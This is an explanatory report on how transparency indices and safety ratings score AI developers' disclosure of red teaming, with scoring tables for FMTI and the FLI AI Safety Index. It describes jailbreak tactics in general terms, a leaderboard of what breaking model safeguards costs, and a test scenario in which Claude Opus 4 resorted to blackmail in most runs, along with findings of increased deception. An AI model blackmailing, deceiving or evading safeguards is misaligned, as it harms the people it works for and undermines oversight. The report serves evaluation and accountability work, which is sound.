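# How transparency indices and safety ratings score AI developers' disclosure of red teaming

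## What is there to disclose about red teaming, and who scores it?

Red teaming means trying to make an AI system behave harmfully, or looking for dangers in it, before other people find them. The name comes from military exercises in which a "red team" plays the enemy, and computer security adopted it long before AI companies did. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind red-team their own models. They also bring in paid contractors, government institutes and independent research groups. They report some of this work in a system card (or model card), the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. They put promises about future testing in a safety framework, a company's published policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. Many of these frameworks date from the AI Seoul Summit of 2024, where companies pledged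 to write them.

Since 2023, several groups outside the industry have scored developers on what they publish, promise or do about such testing. They mean different things by a good score, and "testing" covers several activities that are only loosely similar.

### Red teaming and its neighbors

Some definitions of red teaming are very broad. In an October 2024 report on one set of ratings, TIME described it as "technical efforts to find flaws and vulnerabilities", which would cover almost any test. In the narrower sense, a tester plays an adversary with a goal, such as getting a model to explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen. If the model refuses, the tester tries other approaches, such as claiming a false identity, splitting the request into innocent-looking pieces, or running an automated search through thousands of phrasings, until the model complies or time runs out. Each move depends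 on the model's last answer, so nobody can write out the full test beforehand. In open-ended red teaming, testers also have no fixed goal and look for risks that nobody has listed yet.

A developer worried about the same pathogen could proceed in four other ways.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a fixed scoring method. It is cheap to run and lets evaluators compare models, but a model that refuses every question may still answer a reworded version of one.

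A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model *can* do something hazardous, even if it would normally refuse to do it for an ordinary user. Testers therefore often use a version that refuses less. The result depends heavily on elicitation, which is the effort testers put into getting the model's best performance through tools, coaching or extra training.

A human uplift trial measures how much a model helps people with a task. Researchers give one group the model and another group only ordinary resources, such as a search engine, and compare how far each group gets on the same task.

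Under a bug bounty, finally, a company offers money to outsiders who report a flaw. What it learns depends on who turns up.

These methods can give opposite results for the same model. A model may score worryingly high on a capability evaluation in virology, yet a red team may fail every time it tries to extract that knowledge. Or a red team may break the safeguards in an afternoon, and an uplift trial may then show that the answers give people little help. Raters lose this information when they merge the tests into one grade, as the nonprofit Future of Life Institute does in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). A panel of experts grades AI companies for the index, and the "risk assessment" grade rests on six indicators, including dangerous-capability evaluations, uplift trials, external testing before release, and bug bounties. None of the six titles contains the words "red teaming", and safety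 benchmarks count toward a different grade. A company's risk assessment grade is therefore at best an indirect grade for its red teaming.

### What a full disclosure would contain

Imagine a system card with the sentence: "External experts red-teamed the model before release and found no serious problems." It sounds reassuring and tells the reader almost nothing. To judge the exercise, a reader would need to know:

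- who the testers were, and what they knew about the hazard in question;
- how independent they were: who chose them, who paid them, and whether they could publish without the developer's consent;
- what access they had, from the public chat window at one end to a version without safeguards, or the model's weights, at the other;
- how much time, money and computing power they had, and how many attempts they made;
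- which version of the model they tested, and whether it was the one the developer released;
- what methods they used, and what they counted as a success;
- what they found before the developer added safeguards, and what they found afterward;
- what they did not test.

The ratings already cover parts of this list. According to the scoring sheet in the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025), SaferAI, a French risk-management nonprofit, scores open-ended red teaming partly on the testers' expertise and on their resources, time and access to the model. STREAM, a published standard for reporting dangerous-capability evaluations, covers some of the same items.

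A finding of "no serious problems" is close to meaningless without the number of attempts. Suppose an attack works with probability *p* each time, and suppose (unrealistically) that attempts are independent. The chance that *n* attempts all fail is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which equals 5% when *p* ≈ 3/*n*. So if testers tried 100 times and never got through, the true success rate could still be about 3%, and at that rate an attacker who also tried 100 times would very probably succeed at least once. With 10,000 failures, the figure falls to about 0.03%. This arithmetic is only rough, because real testers learn as they go and real attackers may know tricks the testers did not.

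Results from before and after safeguards are added also need to be read together. If a developer discloses only the results with safeguards, outsiders can't tell whether the model lacks the dangerous knowledge or a filter is blocking it. This matters when someone gets around the filter or steals the weights. It also matters which version of the model was tested, because developers keep changing a model until shortly before release, and sometimes after it.

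Developers seem to leave out limitations more often than anything else. Commenting on the companies with the better model cards, one reviewer for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) complained that the reasoning connecting a given test to the risk it is meant to address, with its qualifications, is usually missing. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that companies run an extensive range of evaluations but give limited insight into their methods and too little detail for an outsider to repeat the evaluations.

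Even a short passage can disclose a lot about red teaming, as an example from outside the developers shows. In July 2026 the research organization FAR.AI tried to break the safeguards of four leading models. The summary in FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives the aim as finding "how much it would cost an attacker to reliably jailbreak each one". A jailbreak is a trick that gets a model to ignore its safeguards. The hazards tested were chemical, biological and cyber attacks. The safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro were each broken for under $300.

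From the list, those few sentences identify the testers, the models, the hazards and the measure of success, and they give a result for each model. They also establish that all four models were tested under the same conditions, a comparison that a developer testing only its own model cannot offer. A reader has to look beyond the summary for the attack methods, the hours spent and the access the testers had. A break for $300 proves that $300 is enough, but "held" means only that these testers, using these methods, had not succeeded by the time they stopped.

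### Done, disclosed, promised, done well

A rater can ask whether a developer ran a test, published it, or has promised to run such tests in future, and whether the test was any good. In practice, developers meet some of these criteria without meeting others.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released its model Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed in its safety framework to share evaluation results. There was a promise and no disclosure at release, and people outside the company could not tell from the missing card how much testing lay behind the model. Anthropic is a case of the reverse. It described open-ended red teaming in research it published in 2022, so it had both done the work and disclosed it. Yet in the July 2025 ratings that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, SaferAI gave Anthropic 0% for identifying unknown risks through open-ended red teaming. SaferAI was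 reading safety frameworks, and a practice that a company once described elsewhere is no commitment to keep it up. The zero is a finding about a policy document. It would be a mistake to read it as a finding about what Anthropic's staff do all day.

Quality is the hardest of the four to score from outside because it depends on the details that developers tend to leave out. Scoring whether a company tested at all is only somewhat easier. A rater can look for published evidence of testing, or ask the company and decide how far to believe the answer.

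### The four raters

Stanford researchers lead the oldest of the four ratings, the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI), with colleagues at other universities. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that others build products on. The team gives a score of 0 or 1 on each of 100 indicators, most of which cover topics other than red teaming, such as training data, energy use and usage policies.

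The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index (the FLI Index) relies on expert judgment. For the July 2026 edition, seven reviewers read evidence on each company and gave letter grades, which the institute averaged. The evidence included a survey with six questions on external testing before release. Five of the nine companies returned the survey: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai.

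SaferAI now scores written commitments, but its first ratings, in October 2024, drew on system cards and research papers as well as policies. It gave six companies scores out of 5, and TIME reported that Anthropic came first with 2.2 and xAI last with 0. By July 2025 the organization had moved to 65 criteria and a percentage scale. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported that SaferAI was reviewing the companies' safety frameworks. The two sets of scores are not comparable, because both the scale and what SaferAI measured had changed.

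Zach Stein-Perlman created AI Lab Watch on his own. He collected actions that he thought developers should take and scored developers on whether they took them. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, he wrote that he did not "feel great about the numbers" and saw the scorecard mostly as a collection of information, though he also thought the numbers were much better than any substitute then available.

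| | FMTI | FLI Index | SaferAI | AI Lab Watch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | University researchers, led from Stanford | Future of Life Institute, with seven outside reviewers | French nonprofit | Zach Stein-Perlman, alone |
| First edition | October 2023 | December 2024 | October 2024 | 2024 |
| Latest edition | December 2025 (third) | July 2026 (fourth) | 2026 | 2025; ended September 2025 |
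| Companies in the latest edition | 13 | 9 | 12 | Leading developers, including Google DeepMind and Meta |
| Evidence | Reports by 7 companies; reports by the FMTI team on the other 6 | Public documents, benchmark results and a company survey, up to June 3, 2026 | Published safety frameworks only | Public information |
| Scale | 0 or 1 on each of 100 indicators | Letter grades, A+ to F | 0–100% | 0–100% |
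| What it mainly scores | Disclosed | Done, and done well | Promised | Done and done well, in one analyst's view |

The bottom row is a simplification. The FLI Index, in particular, also grades the promises companies make in their safety frameworks. Its four indicators for that grade have the same names as the four dimensions of SaferAI's rating system, so agreement between the two about a company's framework is weaker confirmation than agreement between unrelated raters would be.

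The latest FMTI scores cover models that are now well behind the frontier. The list in Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) includes OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 and xAI's Grok 3, but none from 2026. For some 2026 models, Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a newer project, uses trading cards to let readers compare what developers disclose about their tests.

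The ratings of Meta and Google DeepMind show most clearly how much depends on what a rater chooses to score. SaferAI's 2026 assessment puts Meta just ahead of Google DeepMind, 21% to 20%. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, and in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a D+. The difference is partly due to wording. Meta's framework sets out threat scenarios and commits the company to monitoring in fairly explicit terms, while Google DeepMind's relies more on what the company "may" do. This matters much more to a rater who reads only promises than to one who also looks at model cards and safety research.

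## What does the Foundation Model Transparency Index ask about risk testing?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers red teaming through five questions about risk, each worth one point, and a few nearby questions about safeguards and outside researchers. None of the index's 100 questions has red teaming in its title. The scorers judge only what a company discloses, and they follow the wording of each question fairly closely. For example, Google got no points for a long account of its outside red teaming, while Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, got a point for three sentences about a leaderboard.

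### From a company's answer to a score

Every indicator comes with a question, a note on what earns the point, and an invented sample answer that would earn it. For the December 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues describe a process that ran roughly like this:

1. The team invites a company to take part. If the company agrees, the two settle on its flagship model, and the company has four weeks, or six with an extension, to answer all 100 questions in writing.
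2. For some important companies that do not take part, the team writes the report itself from public documents such as model cards, research papers and company websites. An AI agent searches the same kinds of sources, and team members check what it finds.
3. Two team members read each answer separately and give it 0 or 1. If they disagree, as they did on about one answer in ten, they talk it over and settle on a score and a written reason.
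4. The company sees the draft scores and has a week to make a first reply. It can dispute a score, correct an answer or disclose something new, and the typical company gained about nine points this way.
5. The team fixes the final scores and publishes each report with the answers and the reasons.

Seven companies wrote their own reports in 2025: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. According to Stanford CRFM (2025), the university center behind the index, the team wrote the other six, on Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI.

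In Stanford CRFM's *Writer Transparency Report*, Writer first answered a question about which risks it had considered with a list that was "not necessarily limited to" those it named. It later corrected the answer by adding a complete list of four risks. Writer has the point, since the rules require a complete list.

On many questions, a company can also earn the point by disclosing that it doesn't have the practice in question. Writer, for example, disclosed that it has no program that gives outside researchers free credits to use its model, and the scorers gave it the point for researcher credits. This rule is sensible for a transparency index because readers still learn whether the program exists, but a point doesn't necessarily mean that the company has the practice.

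### The risk questions of 2023 and 2024

The first two editions used the same 100 indicators. According to Wan and colleagues' summary, the risk indicators covered whether a company listed its model's risks, whether a layperson could understand the list, whether the company tested for those risks before deployment, and whether outside parties also evaluated them. The indicators on testing covered both unintentional harm, such as bias, and malicious harm, such as disinformation. Separate groups of indicators covered the model's limitations and its trustworthiness. Wan and colleagues do not single out red teaming in their summary.

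For the 2023 edition, the team relied on information companies had already made public, but for 2024 it asked them to submit reports. Entries in the 2024 edition, such as the one on data size in Stanford CRFM's *IBM* (2024), therefore include a line for whether the disclosure is new, so readers can tell what a company published for the index from what it had already published.

For 2025, the team merged the groups on risks, limitations and trustworthiness into one group of five questions. It also made several indicators stricter so that companies would get points only for useful information, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). A company now has to list all the risks it considered; previously, it had to describe several. Wan and colleagues added two questions about outside evaluators because developers often hire experts to look for risks, but how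 independent those experts are remains uncertain.

The newer questions are looser in one respect. The older ones required testing to cover both accidents and misuse. Since 2025, each company has drawn up its own list of risks, and the scorers check its test results against that list, so a company that lists only misuse can pass with results for misuse alone.

### The five questions of 2025

The notes on what earns each point appear beside the answers in every company report, including Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*.

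A company earns the point for the first indicator, "risks taxonomy", by listing all the risks it considered while developing the model, even if some of them do not show up in the finished product. A risk is any possible negative consequence of deploying or using the model, including consequences of what it cannot do or does unreliably. The company can describe the risks in its own terms. The sample answer lists misinformation, harassment, cybersecurity risks, bioweapons design and the leaking of personal information.

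For "risks evaluation", the company has to test the model before release and publish the results at release. The results must be "precise quantifications" of the model's behavior and cover a majority of the risks on the company's own list. In the sample answer, an imaginary company reports how often attacks succeeded in each of its five categories on HarmBench, a public benchmark for automated red teaming. The rates run from 0.01 for harassment to 0.12 for bioweapons design.

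"External reproducibility of risks evaluation" requires a company to provide code and prompts that would let an outsider reproduce all of its risk results. These can differ from the ones the company uses internally, but the code must meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source.

The fourth indicator, "pre-deployment risk evaluation", concerns tests by entities that are significantly or fully independent of the developer. To earn the point, a company must name the entity and disclose any payment between them and the terms of the work, such as who controls the publication of the results. A company can also earn the point by disclosing that no outside entity tested the model before deployment, or by naming every outside entity and giving only the terms that its nondisclosure agreements allow. In the sample answer, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, decides whether to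 publish its results, shows them to the developer first, and takes no money.

To earn the point for "External risk evaluation", a company has to give statistics on all the parties it contracted to evaluate risks, whether or not they are independent and whether they worked before or after release. The figures should cover for-profit and nonprofit organizations, government bodies, independent contractors and individual researchers. A company with no such contracts earns the point by disclosing that.

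None of the five notes mentions red teaming. The term appears in the note for an unrelated indicator, the duration of the final training run. There, a company must make clear whether its figure includes time for "subsequent evaluation and red teaming".

A company can still earn points for red teaming under the five indicators, but only if the red teaming produces the right kind of result. Automated attacks yield success rates, which fit the second indicator well. Open-ended red teaming fits badly, because that indicator gives credit for numbers about risks the company has already listed. If a red team discovered a new way in which a model deceives its users, and the company published a careful description of it, the company's score would not rise unless it also quantified the problem and placed it in its taxonomy.

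The five questions cover the testers' identity, pay and right to publish, as well as numerical results. They leave out other details a reader would want, namely the testers' expertise, how many hours they worked, how many attempts they made, which version of the model they tested, and what they did not test. A separate indicator on "specialized access" covers how many outsiders get early or deeper access to the model, but not what they do with it.

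Because companies can earn credit for disclosing what they did not do, one that runs no risk tests and hires nobody to run any could still score 60%, the same as OpenAI and Anthropic. It would satisfy the first, fourth and fifth notes by listing the risks it considered and disclosing that no outsider tested the model and that it has no contracts with evaluators.

### What 13 companies scored in 2025

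On average, companies earned 32% of the risk points, compared with 40% of the points for disclosing capabilities. The gap is much wider for test results, where twelve of the 13 companies published evaluations of what their models can do and four published evaluations of the risks. Wan and colleagues attribute this to incentives, because good capability results help sell a model and publishing risk results may expose the company to lawsuits.

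The Foundation Model Transparency Index reports that nine companies disclosed a list of risks. AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published risk results at release. Those four and Amazon disclosed the outside parties they contracted with, and only IBM made its risk evaluation reproducible.

Their account does not give the number of companies that earned the point for pre-deployment risk evaluation, but the scores show that there were two: IBM and Writer. Each indicator is worth 20% of the risk score, so the 13 percentages convert to 21 points. The four counts above account for 19 (9 + 4 + 5 + 1), which leaves two for pre-deployment risk evaluation. IBM scored 100%, so it must have one of them. Writer scored 40%, or two points, and is not among the companies that published risk results, made them reproducible or disclosed whom they had contracted. That leaves only two indicators, so Writer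 must have earned both, including pre-deployment risk evaluation. The scorers' entries for the two companies confirm this.

The same reasoning fills in every other cell. Four companies scored zero, so the nine that listed their risks must be the remaining nine.

| Company and model | Report by | Risks taxonomy | Risks evaluation | Reproducible | Pre-deployment | Contracted evaluators | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
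| IBM, Granite 3.3 | Company | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| AI21 Labs, Jamba-1.6 | Company | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | FMTI team | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| OpenAI, o3 | Company | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Amazon, Nova Premier | Company | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Writer, Palmyra X5 | Company | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| DeepSeek, R1 | FMTI team | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | Company | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
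| Meta, Llama 4 | Company | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | FMTI team | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Midjourney, V7 | FMTI team | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral, Medium 3 | FMTI team | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI, Grok 3 | FMTI team | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 9 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 21 |

All four zeros belong to companies that did not write their own reports. The seven companies that did earned 17 of a possible 35 points, while the other six earned 4 of 30, with Anthropic earning three of those four. Self-selection probably explains some of the gap, since a secretive company has little reason to volunteer. But a company that writes its own report can tailor its answers to the questions and disclose information for the first time. The index team may also have missed some documents. On average, the AI agent found relevant information that the human searchers had overlooked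 on 13 of the 100 indicators per company. The team added these findings to its reports, and every company had the chance to correct its own, so a zero is decent evidence that little information is public, but not evidence about what the company tested in private.

### Three companies, question by question

Google earned one of the five points, OpenAI three and IBM all five. Judging by the answers, these scores do not rank the companies by how much they disclose about red teaming.

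Google got its point for listing ten risks. Six are kinds of harmful content, such as hate speech and harassment. The other four come from its Frontier Safety Framework: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cybersecurity; machine-learning research; and deceptive alignment, meaning a model that hides its real aims.

Google lost the next point because it needed results for a majority of the ten risks on that list, and the scorers in Stanford CRFM's report on Google accepted results for only the four framework risks. For the six kinds of content, they found only broad results by type of input and output, with no separate figure for hate speech or harassment. Google also pointed to automated red teaming and to a manual review, which had found that the violations were overwhelmingly false positives or not egregious. The scorers replied that this work did not supply the precise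 quantifications they needed. That seems fair, because an outsider can't check whether violations were "not egregious" without the cases or the counts. On reproducibility, Google wrote that it does not publicly disclose the information.

Its answer about outside testing before release is by far the fullest of the three. Google wrote that:

- a small set of independent groups tested early versions of the model, through structured evaluations, qualitative probing and unstructured red teaming;
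- it chose the groups for their expertise in areas such as cyber risks and autonomous systems, and paid them for their time;
- they could turn the safety filters down or off;
- they designed their own methods, and some worked on the testing full time;
- they wrote their reports independently and handed over their prompts and the model's responses;
- Google staff then rated the severity of what they had found.

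The scorers gave this 0 because Google did not name the groups. Google confirmed that it had contracted outside testers but would not give numbers, so the scorers also gave it 0 for contracted evaluators.

OpenAI's list of risks is much shorter. It contains only the three categories that the company tracks under its own safety framework: biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The o3 system card reports numbers for all three, so OpenAI also earned the second point. According to the company, the card also covers harassment, violent content, jailbreaks, hallucination and bias. If OpenAI had listed these too, as a "complete list" arguably requires, it would have needed numbers for most of the longer list, which it might well have had. Still, companies write their own lists, and the majority test is easier to pass with a short one.

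OpenAI did not get the point for reproducibility. It had published code and prompts for many benchmarks, but Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* notes that these did not seem to cover some of the risk tests, including a simulated network for practicing cyberattacks.

OpenAI named its outside testers, which Google had not done. The US AI Safety Institute, the UK AI Security Institute and METR had early access to the model, Apollo Research tested it for deception, and Pattern Labs tested its cyber skills. The scorers gave OpenAI a 0 here too, because it had left out the terms of the work and any payments. That was reasonable, because a reader who knows that METR tested a model, but not whether METR needed permission to publish bad results, can't tell how independent the test was. Google had disclosed payment and something about the terms, and it didn't get the point either, although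 the two companies' disclosures together covered nearly everything the indicator requires.

OpenAI used the same paragraph to answer the indicator on contracted evaluators and scored 1. The scorers counted "two contracted parties", apparently the two government institutes, although nothing in OpenAI's answer shows that either was under contract.

One of the few red-team figures in OpenAI's answers appears under capabilities instead of risks. OpenAI used examples from red teaming to test a monitor that is meant to block dangerous biology questions. The monitor missed four, which OpenAI reported as a recall of 98.7%. That implies a set of about 300 examples.

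**IBM.** All of IBM's published risk results come from ATTAQ, a fixed set of adversarial questions that IBM's own researchers put together. The company listed seven risks and gave a score for each, where a higher score is better:

| Risk | ATTAQ score |
|---|---|
| Deception | 0.87 |
| Harmful information | 0.86 |
| Violence | 0.86 |
| Explicit content | 0.85 |
| Discrimination | 0.85 |
| Substance abuse | 0.84 |
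| Leaking personal information | 0.81 |

These scores earned IBM the point for evaluation. IBM was also the only company to earn the point for reproducibility, because the questions are public and come with a snippet of code. It disclosed that it holds back any model that averages under 0.8 on ATTAQ, and its seven scores average about 0.85.

IBM's answer has some problems. ATTAQ is a benchmark, so good scores on it do not rule out failure on a reworded question. The list has no separate entry for biological weapons or cyberattacks, the hazards at the center of OpenAI's and Google's frameworks. Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* labels the scores Granite-3.0-8B-Instruct, but the model being assessed was Granite 3.3. Elsewhere in its answers, IBM gives an ATTAQ figure of 8.15, which cannot be on the same scale. The scorers raised none of these problems when they gave the point, and perhaps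 the wording of the note did not require them to.

IBM disclosed that it pays two security companies, Robust Intelligence and HiddenLayer, to red-team "select Granite models" before release. IBM wrote that it has no control over the results, and that both companies deliver them directly to IBM. It passed because it disclosed the names, the terms and the payment. The names alone were also enough for the point on contracted evaluators, because the scorers could count the parties themselves. But IBM described HiddenLayer's work as manual red teaming of Granite-vision, a different model from the text-only one that the index assessed, and it did not state whether Granite 3.3 was among the "select" models. IBM has a perfect risk score, but its five answers contain no findings from either company.

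### The other pass, and Anthropic's failure

Writer's point for pre-deployment risk evaluation is harder to defend than IBM's. Writer's answer repeats the sample answer almost word for word but replaces METR with BFCL, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which measures how well models use software tools. BFCL controls the release of its results, lets Writer review them first, and exchanges no money with the company. The scorers gave the point after finding that the answer disclosed the entity, the terms and the finances. Under the next indicator, however, they wrote that it was "unclear what risk evaluations" the leaderboard carries out.

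The award note allows a developer to earn the point for outside risk evaluation with an evaluation that did not test for risk. It requires the name of whoever did the pre-deployment "analysis", and the sample answer describes a *capabilities* evaluation. The word "risk" appears only in the indicator's title. Writer's point may therefore rest only on a test of skill with software tools. Under the indicator for contracted evaluators, Writer did disclose that it had hired one outside party to assess bias and other risks of the model. But it did not name that party, the scorers gave it 0, and it published no risk results.

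Anthropic earned its three points for its list of risks, its published results and its contracted evaluators. It probably missed the point for pre-deployment evaluation for the same reason as OpenAI. Under a different indicator in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, the company names the US and UK government institutes as the only two government partners with early access to Claude 4. At least some testers were therefore publicly identified, but the terms of their work and any payment were not disclosed. Anthropic also objected to a question about how many customers had early access, arguing that the number has no clear bearing on how responsibly the company behaves.

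In the report on Anthropic, the company gets one point for risks evaluation, based on evidence that includes jailbreak tests, attacks with hidden instructions on a model that operates a computer, a trial of how far the model helps people acquire biological weapons, and a test scenario in which Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 84% of runs. IBM also got one point, for its seven benchmark scores.

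### Safeguards, bug bounties and safe harbor

Outside the risk group, the indicator most relevant to red teaming is "mitigations efficacy". To pass, a company must report risk results from before and after it trained the model to behave safely. OpenAI passed by comparing versions of o3 with and without refusals on biology and cybersecurity tests, though the scorers noted that this shows the combined effect of its safeguards, not the effect of each one. Google failed because it compared one model with the next instead of comparing the same model before and after safety training.

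Only Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed how well their mitigations work, though Wan and colleagues also count IBM. IBM said it does not measure risk before mitigation because the model cannot yet follow instructions at that stage and the usual benchmarks do not suit it. The scorers accepted this explanation under a provision for companies that do not "mitigate risk in this way". The company Writer invoked the same provision without giving a reason, and the scorers refused because it had said elsewhere that it uses training to reduce risk, although IBM had said the same.

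Two more indicators concern people who attack a model without being invited to a private test. The bug bounty indicator is unusual because it measures what a company does, namely whether it runs a public reward program that covers the model. The safe harbor indicator covers whether the company discloses its policy on legal action against outsiders who do research in good faith. Researchers who fear a lawsuit may not look for flaws, or may not report the ones they find. Both indicators belong to a group of seven on monitoring after release, where the average score was 43%. IBM passed all seven, while Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI passed none. The bug bounty indicator is one of only two in the index that OpenAI passed and Anthropic did not.

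IBM's bounty offers up to $100,000 in total. According to IBM Research's *IBM further strengthens Granite for enterprise deployment with HackerOne*, the program starts with a separate filter, Granite Guardian, running alongside the model, so hackers attack the two together. But IBM releases Granite's weights publicly, so anyone can run the model without the filter. Potential victims of someone who does this would learn rather little from the bounty's results.

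### Five points in a hundred

Risk testing has little effect on a company's total score. The five risk indicators are worth 5 points out of 100, or 8 with the indicators for mitigations efficacy, the bug bounty and safe harbor. Training data has 20 indicators and computing power has 9. Each indicator is worth one point, so disclosing how much water the final training run used counts as much as publishing a reproducible evaluation of the model's risks.

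In the 2025 results, risk disclosure accounted for 21 of the roughly 529 points that the 13 companies earned in total, or about 4%. IBM beat AI21 Labs by 95 points to 66, and only 2 points of that 29-point gap came from the risk indicators. A company can even outrank others that disclose more about risk. Writer published no risk results but came second overall, well ahead of Anthropic and OpenAI, which published many. Google would have gained four points by meeting every risk indicator, fewer than it could have gained by disclosing the computing power used for Gemini.

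## How does FLI's AI Safety Index grade risk testing?

Red teaming counts toward the "Risk Assessment" grade in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. In the July 2026 edition, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+ for risk assessment. Meta got a D+, xAI got a D-, and DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral each got an F. FLI's reviewers decide for themselves how much each piece of evidence should count, whereas the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI) team checks every answer against a written rule for earning the point.

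### From evidence to a letter

The institute picked nine companies, mainly by their models' rankings on a public leaderboard in April 2026. On April 20 it sent them a survey of 35 questions on topics such as outside testing and whistleblower protection. Five companies returned it. xAI, which had answered the previous survey, was among the four that did not. The institute's staff also collected public evidence up to June 3, including system cards, research papers, company policies, news reports and benchmark results. They sorted the material into grading sheets covering 37 indicators in six domains. Each sheet gives an indicator's scope, the reason for including it, any relevant laws, and the evidence on each company.

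Seven outside experts received the sheets and the survey answers on June 3. According to the Future of Life Institute's two-page summary, they worked as volunteers. Each expert graded only the domains in their own field and gave each company one letter per domain, not one per indicator. The indicators had no set weights, so one reviewer could treat outside testing as decisive while another gave more weight to bug bounties. The institute converted the letters to numbers (4.0 for an A, 3.0 for a B, down to 0 for an F, with steps of 0.3 or 0.4 for pluses and minuses). It averaged the reviewers' numbers within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores.

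For Risk Assessment, the reviewers had this scale as a guide:

| Grade | Quality of testing | Outside review | Serious harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Comprehensive and state of the art; valid and reproducible | Strong | No serious potential |
| B | Robust; good validity and elicitation | Limited | Well controlled |
| C | Partial; uneven validity or elicitation | Little | Mostly controlled |
| D | Fragmented; weak validity and elicitation | None | Poorly controlled |
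| F | No credible assessment | None | Uncontrolled |

A company can meet the criteria in one of the three right-hand columns without meeting those in the others. For example, a company might test a model thoroughly, let outsiders check the work, and discover that the model would greatly help bioterrorists. As the scale is worded, that company can't get an A, because an A requires "no serious harm potential". Reviewers may well use their discretion in such a case. Still, a grade that can fall because a company found something alarming is an awkward measure of how thoroughly the company tested.

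The grades also apply to particular models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Meta's Muse Spark and Grok 4.1. Newer versions of three of these, GPT-5.6, Grok 4.5 and Muse Spark 1.1, were already out by July 21, according to *AISN #77*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). For xAI, the institute took its risk-testing evidence from the November 2025 model card for Grok 4.1, although its benchmark results in another domain are for the newer Grok 4.3.

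### What the companies tested for

The indicator on dangerous-capability evaluations covers tests for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, and models that deceive people or pursue goals of their own. The institute also recorded tests for manipulation. It looked only at testing before public release, because companies disclose too little about the models they use internally.

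This is what the five companies with any relevant evidence concluded about their own models:

| Hazard | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Needs strong safeguards; can't help design novel weapons | High, below Critical | Below alert threshold | High before safeguards, moderate or lower after | No risk level given |
| Cyberattacks | About the same as Opus 4.6 | High, below Critical | Alert threshold reached, critical level not | Moderate | No risk level given |
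| Automated AI research | Below threshold | Below High | Below alert threshold | Moderate or lower | No evidence |
| Scheming and misalignment | Very low risk, but higher than for older models | Slightly more misaligned than older models; nothing severe | Below alert threshold | Covered with AI research | More deception than before; no risk level given |
| Manipulation | Needs a lot of human direction | No evidence | Below alert threshold | No evidence | Covered with misalignment |

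Each company uses its own thresholds, so a reader cannot compare "High" at OpenAI with "high" at Meta. Only Meta's biology entry in the table gives a risk level both with and without safeguards, so outsiders can see how much the level depends on them.

Red teaming in the narrow sense appears most clearly in Anthropic's biology tests, in which nine biology experts and two chemistry experts probed Claude Opus 4.7. They found it strong at pulling together published research and weak at anything that needed a new approach. It also tended to be overconfident that its plans would work, and the experts had to steer it a good deal in catastrophic scenarios. The reviewers' sheet gives the number of experts and their conclusions, but not how long they worked.

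OpenAI relied more on structured tests with human baselines. One used 52 laboratory protocols with three troubleshooting questions on each, and OpenAI compared the model with 12 PhD holders. An expert at the 80th percentile scored 36.4%. The sheet omits GPT-5.5's score on this test, so reviewers who wanted it had to follow the link to the system card.

Several cyberattack tests had become too easy. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 96% of the challenges on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of OpenAI's own collection. Anthropic and OpenAI both added harder tests. Anthropic had its model try to exploit crashes in the Firefox browser, and OpenAI had GPT-5.5 look for flaws in widely used, well-defended software. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 below "Critical" because it could not produce a complete working attack on such targets by itself.

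The model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro refers readers to a longer report on its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro, and the institute took many of its details on Google from that report. To test for automated AI research, Google used a benchmark of seven research tasks but left out two that require internet access.

Google also changed the model slightly after the final round of safety tests. In the survey, it chose the option for companies that describe all such changes in the model's documentation, but added a comment that the model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro doesn't mention them. The Future of Life Institute recorded only the favorable part of this answer on the reviewers' sheet. The published survey also shows the same answer, including its references to Gemini, in OpenAI's column, presumably by mistake.

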